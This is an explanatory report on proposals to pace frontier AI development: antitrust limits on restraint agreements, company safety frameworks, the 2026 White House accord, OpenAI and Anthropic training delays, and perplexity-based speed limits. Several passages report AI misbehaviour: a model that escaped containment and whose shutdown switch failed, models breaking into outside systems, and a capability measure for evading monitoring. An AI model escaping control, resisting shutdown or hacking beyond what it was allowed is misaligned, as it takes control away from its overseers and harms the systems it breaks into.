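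The complaint has weaknesses. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to state facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel behaviour alone isn't enough. When Musk wrote "Dario is right", he may have been accepting a deal or just sharing an opinion. The public statements didn't specify a speed, date or model, so it is hard to tell what would count as breaking the alleged agreement. Lehane's confirmation may be better evidence, but that depends on whether the companies spent those weeks discussing safety methods or how fast to go.

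According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the plaintiffs also concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product, which makes damages hard to prove. An order against future harm is easier to get, because the plaintiffs would only have to show that they are likely to suffer a loss. Speaking openly doesn't protect the companies, since the engineers' ban was illegal even though they had published it in a code of ethics.

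By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, none of which had yet responded in court. Levine gives deadlines of 14 October for OpenAI and 15 October for the others, and a first case conference on 23 December. The court had not decided whether the four subscribers could represent anyone else.

### Should Congress grant an exemption?

The argument for an exemption starts with the engineers' case, in which the Supreme Court said that only Congress could decide whether their field was too dangerous for ordinary competition. Companies that believe this about AI are therefore right to take the question to Congress. If each of them would slow down only when the others do, as in a stag hunt, then a law against exchanging promises could keep all of them racing when they would rather stop. Competition law also rests on the assumption that competition benefits customers in the end, but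 a race that ended in catastrophe would do them great harm.

Measures short of an exemption wouldn't remove the legal risk. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of unnamed antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance or review letters from the agencies would be useful. Such letters would help with shared tests and research, but they don't bind private plaintiffs, so the subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved everything the companies did. Felstead adds that federal enforcement decisions don't bind state attorneys general either, and that the prospect of years in court can deter a company from an agreement it might have defended successfully.

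Opponents of an exemption can point to the carmakers, who used their cooperation on pollution to avoid competing to reduce it. One of the Chamber's experts mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Leading AI companies could do the same by agreeing on limits that suit them and keep smaller rivals behind. Cartels have often lasted for years despite the threat of prosecution, and a cartel covered by the exemption would not face that threat. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

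A stronger objection is that an exemption would allow companies to promise restraint but wouldn't require it, so a developer that wanted to keep racing could stay out and take the others' customers. DuPont wanted a treaty and DNA suppliers wanted a law because these measures would also bind their competitors. Another of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation because the leading developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public on their own. A legal limit on all frontier developers would solve the antitrust problem and also bind domestic developers that would otherwise stay out of an agreement.

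If Congress is willing to act, a binding limit is better than a broad exemption. A narrow exemption makes more sense as a temporary measure while lawmakers work out what the limit should be. It could resemble the 2006 law on vaccines and drugs, with officials attending the meetings, approval for each agreement and an expiry date. Those conditions would answer much of the "moat-digging" charge, because officials could reject terms that mainly protected the leading companies. They would also require a government that wants AI companies to slow down, and Trump has rejected the executives' calls for regulation.

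Even an act of Congress permitting such an agreement would settle its legality only in American courts. The companies also sell their models in Europe, where the European Commission could still investigate it as an agreement to limit technical development.

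## What have AI developers agreed, and what have they held back?

By December 2026 the leading American AI developers had jointly promised to monitor and audit their models, but they had not promised one another to slow down. Some of their leaders had said that the whole industry should go slower, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each delayed part of their work. A chief executive can endorse a slower pace in one sentence, while a company that keeps a joint commitment to audits has to hire auditors and answer their questions. Delaying a training run gives rivals time to catch up, so it is the best evidence that a company means what it says.

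### Early promises

In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was meant for the near tie that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to succeeding. OpenAI and Anthropic still compete, although senior people at both signed a statement in July 2026 saying that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

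In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from new technology, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for a verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose one if the developers did not act quickly. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Developers ignored the letter, as the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges. Musk announced his own new AI company, xAI, about four months after the letter was published.

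Companies were more willing to promise safety measures. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to let outsiders test models before release, protect the files that contain a trained model, and share information about risks. The commitments did not limit what a company could build.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level at which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed alongside OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. This is the closest that rival AI developers have come to a joint promise of restraint. But each company set its own threshold, and its duty to stop didn't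 depend on whether the others stopped.

### What the safety frameworks say about rivals

A company that promises to stop at a dangerous level also has to decide what to do if a competitor reaches that level and continues. Several frameworks cover this case, and their provisions for it have changed over time.

| Company and version | If a rival goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Would pause training if it could not meet its own safety standards; might loosen them in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe |
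| Anthropic, October 2024 | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones; would then admit the overall risk and press the American government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its use of the framework's protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that other products already create might not count |
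| OpenAI, April 2025 | Might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards; would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its general promise to pause alone; would delay development if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |

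Anthropic's exception grew with each version. At first it covered a rogue state, then any careless competitor, and by 2026 Anthropic could continue simply because it wasn't ahead. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no exception for rivals, but the company added one in 2025.

The companies argue that one developer's safeguards do little good once another has released something equally dangerous without them. They also argue that if the careful developers stop, the careless ones will set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the 2026 change by saying that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

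But every company can reason this way about every other, and then the least careful developer determines everyone's standards. Each company also judges its rivals' safeguards for itself, usually from the outside. If company A wrongly believes that B has released a dangerous model without protection and lowers its own requirements, C can cite A to justify doing the same, and B can cite both. OpenAI's clause slows this process because it requires OpenAI to announce the change publicly and assess that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But the clause doesn't commit OpenAI to slow down if its rivals do, which a restraint agreement would also need.

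### The calls of June and July 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement. According to Quartz (2026), Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, wrote it. They reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, now wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase. Engineers were also producing roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Neither number measures progress directly, since people may still choose which experiments to run, and more code doesn't always mean better models.

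Clark and Favaro wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) describes their proposal as a coordinated, verifiable arrangement for use if AI systems improved themselves faster than society could manage. They argued that without such an arrangement, companies and governments would have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure.

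Anthropic had asked for a way to slow or stop development, but it hadn't asked anyone to use it yet, and it didn't announce a pause of its own. Some coverage misreported this as a call for an immediate pause. Fortune wrote that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also describes it as asking the major laboratories to slow down or stop for a time.

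Critics have challenged both the claimed danger and the proposed slowdown. In *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project, a group of academic researchers, disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* adds that frontier AI's dependence on massive computing infrastructure complicates any attempt to monitor or enforce a slowdown. But large data centres are easier to monitor than research methods, which weakens that objection.

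In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request was that the American government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

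The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Amodei. Many of these people could influence their own company's pace, but the statement committed none of them to do so. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, seems to have noticed this gap. He wrote in a personal comment that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

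The statement may still have been useful. In a stag hunt, a developer holds back only if it expects the others to, and a list of over a thousand names shows each company that people at its rivals share its worry. The list doesn't show whether the people who control the budgets would act on that worry.

### Twelve September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at ten in the morning, Washington time, on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Musk quoted it with approval. At half past twelve Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and at seven in the evening Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

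Berkowitz found Musk's reply the most surprising because Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk did stay out of the 2026 calls, but he signed the 2023 open letter and then launched a competitor to the companies he and the other signatories had asked to stop. His record is a good reason not to assume that people who sign such a call will act on it.

The four leaders did not specify a speed, a date or any model they would delay. Berkowitz pointed out the next day that they hadn't agreed on what "slow" meant or what outside oversight should involve. The four did not include anyone from Meta, another frontier developer. Their only firm promise was to admit embedded evaluators, which a company could do without slowing down.

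### The White House accord

Seventeen days later, on 29 September, President Trump met technology executives at the White House and published a one-page accord, with signatures on a second page. Trump signed it along with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Nvidia makes the chips on which most developers train their models, so it has a financial interest in more training.

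Trump called the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026: *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Its other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes the contents better. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes most of the text, which asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of controls and audits.

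| Layer | What each company should do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they don't hack systems in unintended ways | How much danger is too much |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | How free the team is from the managers it checks |
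| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Whom to hire and what to publish |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the work, receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems | What to do when a repair would delay a release |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord allows for these measures to become law eventually, but the companies committed to them regardless.

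Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. He said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings. Chinese developers did not sign, nor did Amazon or Microsoft, which had both joined the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

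None of the four layers limits how fast a company trains new models or how capable they may become. The Seoul commitments required a company to stop if it couldn't control the risk, but the 2026 accord has no such requirement. The accord makes each company responsible for developing "its own technology safely", so no company's duties depend on what the others do. It is an industry safety code, like Responsible Care for chemical companies, and doesn't meet the definition of a restraint agreement.

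Unlike Responsible Care in its early years, the accord calls for an outside auditor from the start. It also makes directors responsible for hearing bad news that managers might prefer to ignore. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. A board committee might have heard those warnings, but it would also have to be willing to overrule the executives, and the accord gives it no backing from a regulator like the one that could close a nuclear plant.

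The accord also has no equivalent of the grades that nuclear operators shared. An auditor's findings go to the board of the company it audited. Unless the companies exchange results at their regular meetings, Google will know little more about OpenAI's controls than it did before.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, while David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In November Amodei said the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That gives the accord too much credit, because an auditor who checks whether controls work doesn't necessarily get an employee's access.

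### Work that OpenAI delayed

AI companies had held back finished models before 2026. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because it feared misuse, and then released it in stages until November. In 2022 Anthropic completed an early version of Claude but did not release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT that November started one. By waiting, Anthropic probably lost an early lead with customers and delayed the race by a few months at most.

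The delays of 2026 went further because they affected training as well as release. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level of danger in its safety framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company paused some work on the model. A few days later Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that it was tightening restrictions on testing Astra.

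On 18 August OpenAI announced a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and a grading system rewards its successes. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

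OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the slowdown, the July break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. The company wanted time to secure its training and testing environments, extend its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work, and advance its alignment research. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

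OpenAI did at least some of that work. In October, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* reported that the company now monitored every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as Astra. OpenAI's suspicion about the model also proved well founded. In December the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could take over its hardest simulated company network unaided when their safeguards were off, and said this supported the Critical rating. The delay had given OpenAI time to build protections around this dangerous capability, and by December it was selling the successor.

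OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models again in September, after a model escaped containment and its shutdown switch failed, according to TechSpot. Altman endorsed pacing the same month, but the company paused in response to its own failure.

A two-week pause would use up only about a fifteenth of the seven-month lead over Chinese developers that Epoch AI estimated. The hold on the largest run probably mattered more, because a company plans its next generation of models around such runs. But OpenAI could still use the chips for smaller runs, safety research or customers.

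### Work that Anthropic delayed

In the autumn Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It also adopted a 14-day rule on using new models to build others. In November Amodei presented the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards a law he was proposing, and he hoped to formalize them over time. The law would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and a duty to pace the frontier.

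A rule on a company's internal use of its models addresses a different danger from a rule on their release. If each model speeds up work on the next, and Anthropic puts it to that work immediately, the people who check for defects have less and less time between generations. A flaw in one model could also affect the next before anyone noticed. Waiting a fixed number of days before a model starts that work sets a minimum time between generations, however fast the research becomes.

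Such a rule therefore slows a developer more as AI improves. Suppose a developer brings a new model into its own research every six months. Even a full 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by less than 8 percent. If the cycle shrank to one month, the same wait would lengthen it by nearly half. A rule that causes little delay in 2026 could become the main limit on a company's progress within a year or two, and the temptation to relax it would grow at the same rate.

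Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. This is the company's own account, and companies seldom publicize decisions that put revenue first. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology has great benefits. However, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

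### Telling a safety delay from an ordinary one

AI projects often run late for reasons unrelated to danger. In 2025 Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, after its engineers struggled to improve it enough. OpenAI staggered the launch of GPT-4.5 that year because it had run out of chips. Later that year OpenAI twice delayed a model that anyone would be able to download, first because the research team had found something worth adding, and then to run more safety tests. Outsiders could not tell how much of the second delay was due to safety.

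A company that has to wait anyway loses nothing by calling the wait a precaution, and it looks responsible. It may even promote its product this way, as critics said OpenAI did in 2019 when it described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release in full.

Several facts distinguish OpenAI's August slowdown from an ordinary delay. The company's April 2025 framework already called for halting development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The slowdown followed a public accident, and OpenAI named the work it had stopped. An outside body later confirmed Astra's abilities, so the model wasn't too weak to sell. None of this proves that the largest run would otherwise have started on time, because OpenAI could have been short of chips or still fixing its training methods. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by checking budgets and chip schedules.

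For Anthropic's pretraining delay, the equivalent evidence would be a planned start date set before the decision, and proof that the chips and data were ready. The 14-day rule is easier to check from inside a company, because the company has records of when researchers first used a model and what they used it for.

### Share offerings, revenue and rivals' releases

Anthropic made its June appeal days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. By late September its draft prospectus set out a path to more than $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Prospectuses normally list everything that could go wrong, partly to protect the company if shareholders later sue, so the warning is weak evidence either way about Anthropic's sincerity.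 Sceptics can still read both the appeal and the warning as advertisements for powerful technology.

The spending plans are better evidence of the pressure. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a securities filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause in training, but it can meet the commitments only if sales grow several times over. That probably requires much better models, so a long slowdown would make the commitments hard to meet.

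OpenAI had postponed its own share offering, so it had no public shareholders who might have been impatient with pauses like the one in August. Postponing was a smaller sacrifice than it first appeared, because in late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return. At the reported valuation of about $1.4 trillion, that would mean giving up only about 2 percent of the company.

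Rivals' product releases add pressure from week to week. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented many new products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Meta released its most capable models on 12 October, and Anthropic released a stronger Claude on 9 November. Companies had probably trained much of this before September, so the releases don't prove that anyone broke a promise to slow down, though they show that companies were not yet delaying new products.

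A joint slowdown would remove part of this pressure, because customers couldn't leave for a rival that had kept improving. Developers would still face pressure from debts, chip orders and investors who paid for growth. Frontier models are nearly all that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, whereas CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business.

### Has anyone slowed down because a rival did?

Amodei calls his theory of how restraint might spread without any agreement a "Race to the Top". If Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some engineers will choose to work there because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that after a few of these conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He admits a tension in the theory, because a company influences its rivals most when it is ahead,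 but staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

The history of the safety frameworks gives him some support. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But loosening seems to spread the same way. Anthropic widened its exception for when rivals are careless in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar one six months later. Developers also give up much less by copying these practices than they would by slowing down. The clearest case of one developer matching another in 2026 concerned access rather than pace. On the day Amodei announced that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised to do the same.

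No developer is publicly known to have delayed a model because another had agreed to do the same. OpenAI's August pause came before the September endorsements, and none of its main rivals announced a matching pause. OpenAI's September pause followed an accident. Amodei describes Anthropic's delays as voluntary and unilateral.

That last description is weaker evidence than the dates. Since the subscribers sued in September, any company that slowed down in response to a rival has had a strong legal reason to present the decision as entirely its own. The public record would look much the same if Anthropic had delayed pretraining partly because it expected OpenAI to hold back too. There is less doubt about why OpenAI paused, because a specific accident or test result prompted each pause.

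## Could the limits now proposed for AI work?

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate plans for limiting AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants Congress to set the limits and an agency to enforce them. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want developers to agree on limits among themselves. Neither plan has taken effect, and neither could bind a Chinese developer.

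### From three steps to five principles

Amodei's September essay set out three steps, each involving more parties than the one before. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has since done. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with their governments' help because of competition law. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, mainly China. Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some might be much harder than others.

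Starting with the democracies makes enforcement easier, because American companies are subject to American courts. But it also means presenting China with terms it didn't help write. The Decoder criticized Amodei's June essay for Cold War logic, saying it treated cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that separates itself from autocracies. In his November essay, Amodei still asks the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates.

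In that essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and describes what each principle would require. The last column lists questions an agency would still have to settle.

| Principle | What the law would require | What an agency would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Which incidents are serious |
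| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or a training run | How much evidence justifies blocking |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders | What they may publish |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model helps improve the next | What "significantly" means |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security | Where the threshold is, and what gains match it |

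An agency with these powers could stop a company from training a model even if the model posed no imminent danger. Parekh compares this to a license to train. Anthropic had asked for much less in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator.

Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill still needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

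### A wait before AI builds AI

The proposed wait would limit how quickly improvements can build on one another. If a company has to wait 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, it can go through at most about four generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself allows 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could get longer over time.

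A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Suppose the rule applies to any model at least 10 percent better than the one before, and a company makes each model 5 percent better. After 15 steps its models would be about twice as good, and the company would never have had to wait. The agency could close this loophole by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait.

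Safety work is harder to deal with. Anthropic lets its staff use a new model for safety and security research during the 14-day delay, which seems sensible because the delay is meant to help that work. But research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful for building the next model. An embedded evaluator would have to judge the real purpose of each project.

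### OpenAI's limits and perplexity

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports building smarter AI but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control.

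Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a violator. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of the plan as published, though OpenAI had already suggested a way to measure progress towards a limit.

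Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that it didn't see in training. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a test text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64. Its cube root, 1/4, is the typical probability of a correct token. Perplexity is one divided by that probability, or 4. The model would get the same score by choosing evenly among four tokens each time, while a perfect predictor would score 1.

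Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 1.39 in this example. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements on its own code. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) lists the losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token therefore rose from 37 percent with GPT-3.5 to 47 percent with the later model.

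Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example would be a successor to the current method of reading the reasoning that models write out.

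There may be little time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is an artifact of how OpenAI measured the loss. The article expresses doubt about this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

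### Kaplan's objections

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and raised three objections to using loss as a limit.

First, loss measures only pretraining, so it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

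Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure, since the way they train a model or format a test can change the model's loss. A company close to the limit would also want its model to predict text badly, which is the reverse of the usual incentive. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

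Scores can mislead even when nobody is cheating. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100, but one company's software divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other's into 150. The loss per token is 0.80 for the first model and 0.67 for the second. Only the second would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that the company wasn't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference would be easy. They seem to be right about the adjustment, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models the same score. Rivals would still need a common test text, kept secret so that nobody could train on it.

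Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers similarly encouraged both sides to add warheads. Companies could also spend the waiting period finding better training methods, as Lorica notes, and then advance quickly once the limit rose.

Ivanov's data suggest that a perplexity limit would still slow progress. Among 19 models that anyone can download, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year at a given perplexity, while the scores of the best open models rose by 13.3. If the same held for the leading American models, a limit would slow progress to no less than about 52 percent of its speed without one. The estimate is uncertain because companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning once they could no longer improve pretraining.

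Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combined limit would be harder to avoid by shifting effort, but developers could more easily dispute whether someone had crossed it. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about the last measure.

### A standards body and other options

A standards body, which Hassabis has proposed, could settle technical questions such as which test text to use and how to count tokens. Common tests are also less likely to break competition law than a private promise to slow down. But a standards body could not by itself stop a company from training a model. It would need a regulator's backing, as the nuclear operators' institute had.

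The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman has told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry has discussed, and expresses doubt that all the frontier developers will easily agree on one. Limits on computing power have some support outside the companies. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, preferred them to any limit on capability and ranked delays before deployment second. He argued that companies under a capability limit would keep discovering better methods, and that if China then stole those methods, the slowdown would probably end suddenly.

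A limit on computing power would have to cover more than the size of a single training run. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). A cap at that level would have allowed all of those models. Limiting the total computing power a company uses for research would restrict the company more, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from work for customers on the same chips. Amodei considered such a limit in September but now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer.

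### How long would an American lead last?

A common objection to pacing is that it lets China gain on the United States. How soon China would catch up depends on the size of the American lead and how much American companies slow down. Let L be the American lead, measured in months of progress at China's speed, and let f be the American speed as a fraction of China's. China gains 1 − f months of progress each month and catches up after L/(1 − f) months.

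A leader that is nine months ahead and moves at two-thirds of its rival's speed therefore stays ahead for 27 months. In that time the rival makes 27 months of progress, while the leader adds 18 to its original nine. For several leads and speeds, the table shows how many months the rival takes to catch up.

| Lead | Full stop | Half speed | Two-thirds speed | Nine-tenths speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
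| 6 months | 6 | 12 | 18 | 60 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 21 | 70 |
| 9 months | 9 | 18 | 27 | 90 |
| 12 months | 12 | 24 | 36 | 120 |

Epoch AI estimates that the American lead over China has averaged seven months since 2023. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. If a company three months ahead of its American rivals slowed to two-thirds speed alone, they would catch up in nine months. This is why Amodei wants the companies to slow down together.

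Estimates based on released models may miss part of the lead. Anthropic's published charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model is much more capable than anything the company sells. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than estimated.

The formula assumes that both sides move at constant speeds and that the rival neither steals the leader's work nor gains speed by copying it. A rival that stole the leader's model files could erase the lead overnight. The assumption of constant speeds is doubtful if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and moves at two-thirds speed, but the rival doubles its speed after six months. The gap has shrunk to seven months by then, and the rival closes it in just over five more months. It catches up after about 11 months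 instead of 27.

Export controls have the opposite effect. If chip shortages slowed the rival to 80 percent of its earlier speed, the same nine-month lead would last more than five years. This explains why Amodei wants to pace development while keeping the controls.

But a leader that slows down alone can delay a dangerous model by at most its lead of L months, so slowing to two-thirds speed doesn't gain it 27 months of safety. If the leader would build the model in D months at full speed, a rival that keeps going will build it in L + D months, whatever the leader does. In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might give safety researchers "an extra year or two". By his estimate of the lead, American companies could rarely gain more than a year unless China slowed down too.

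### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

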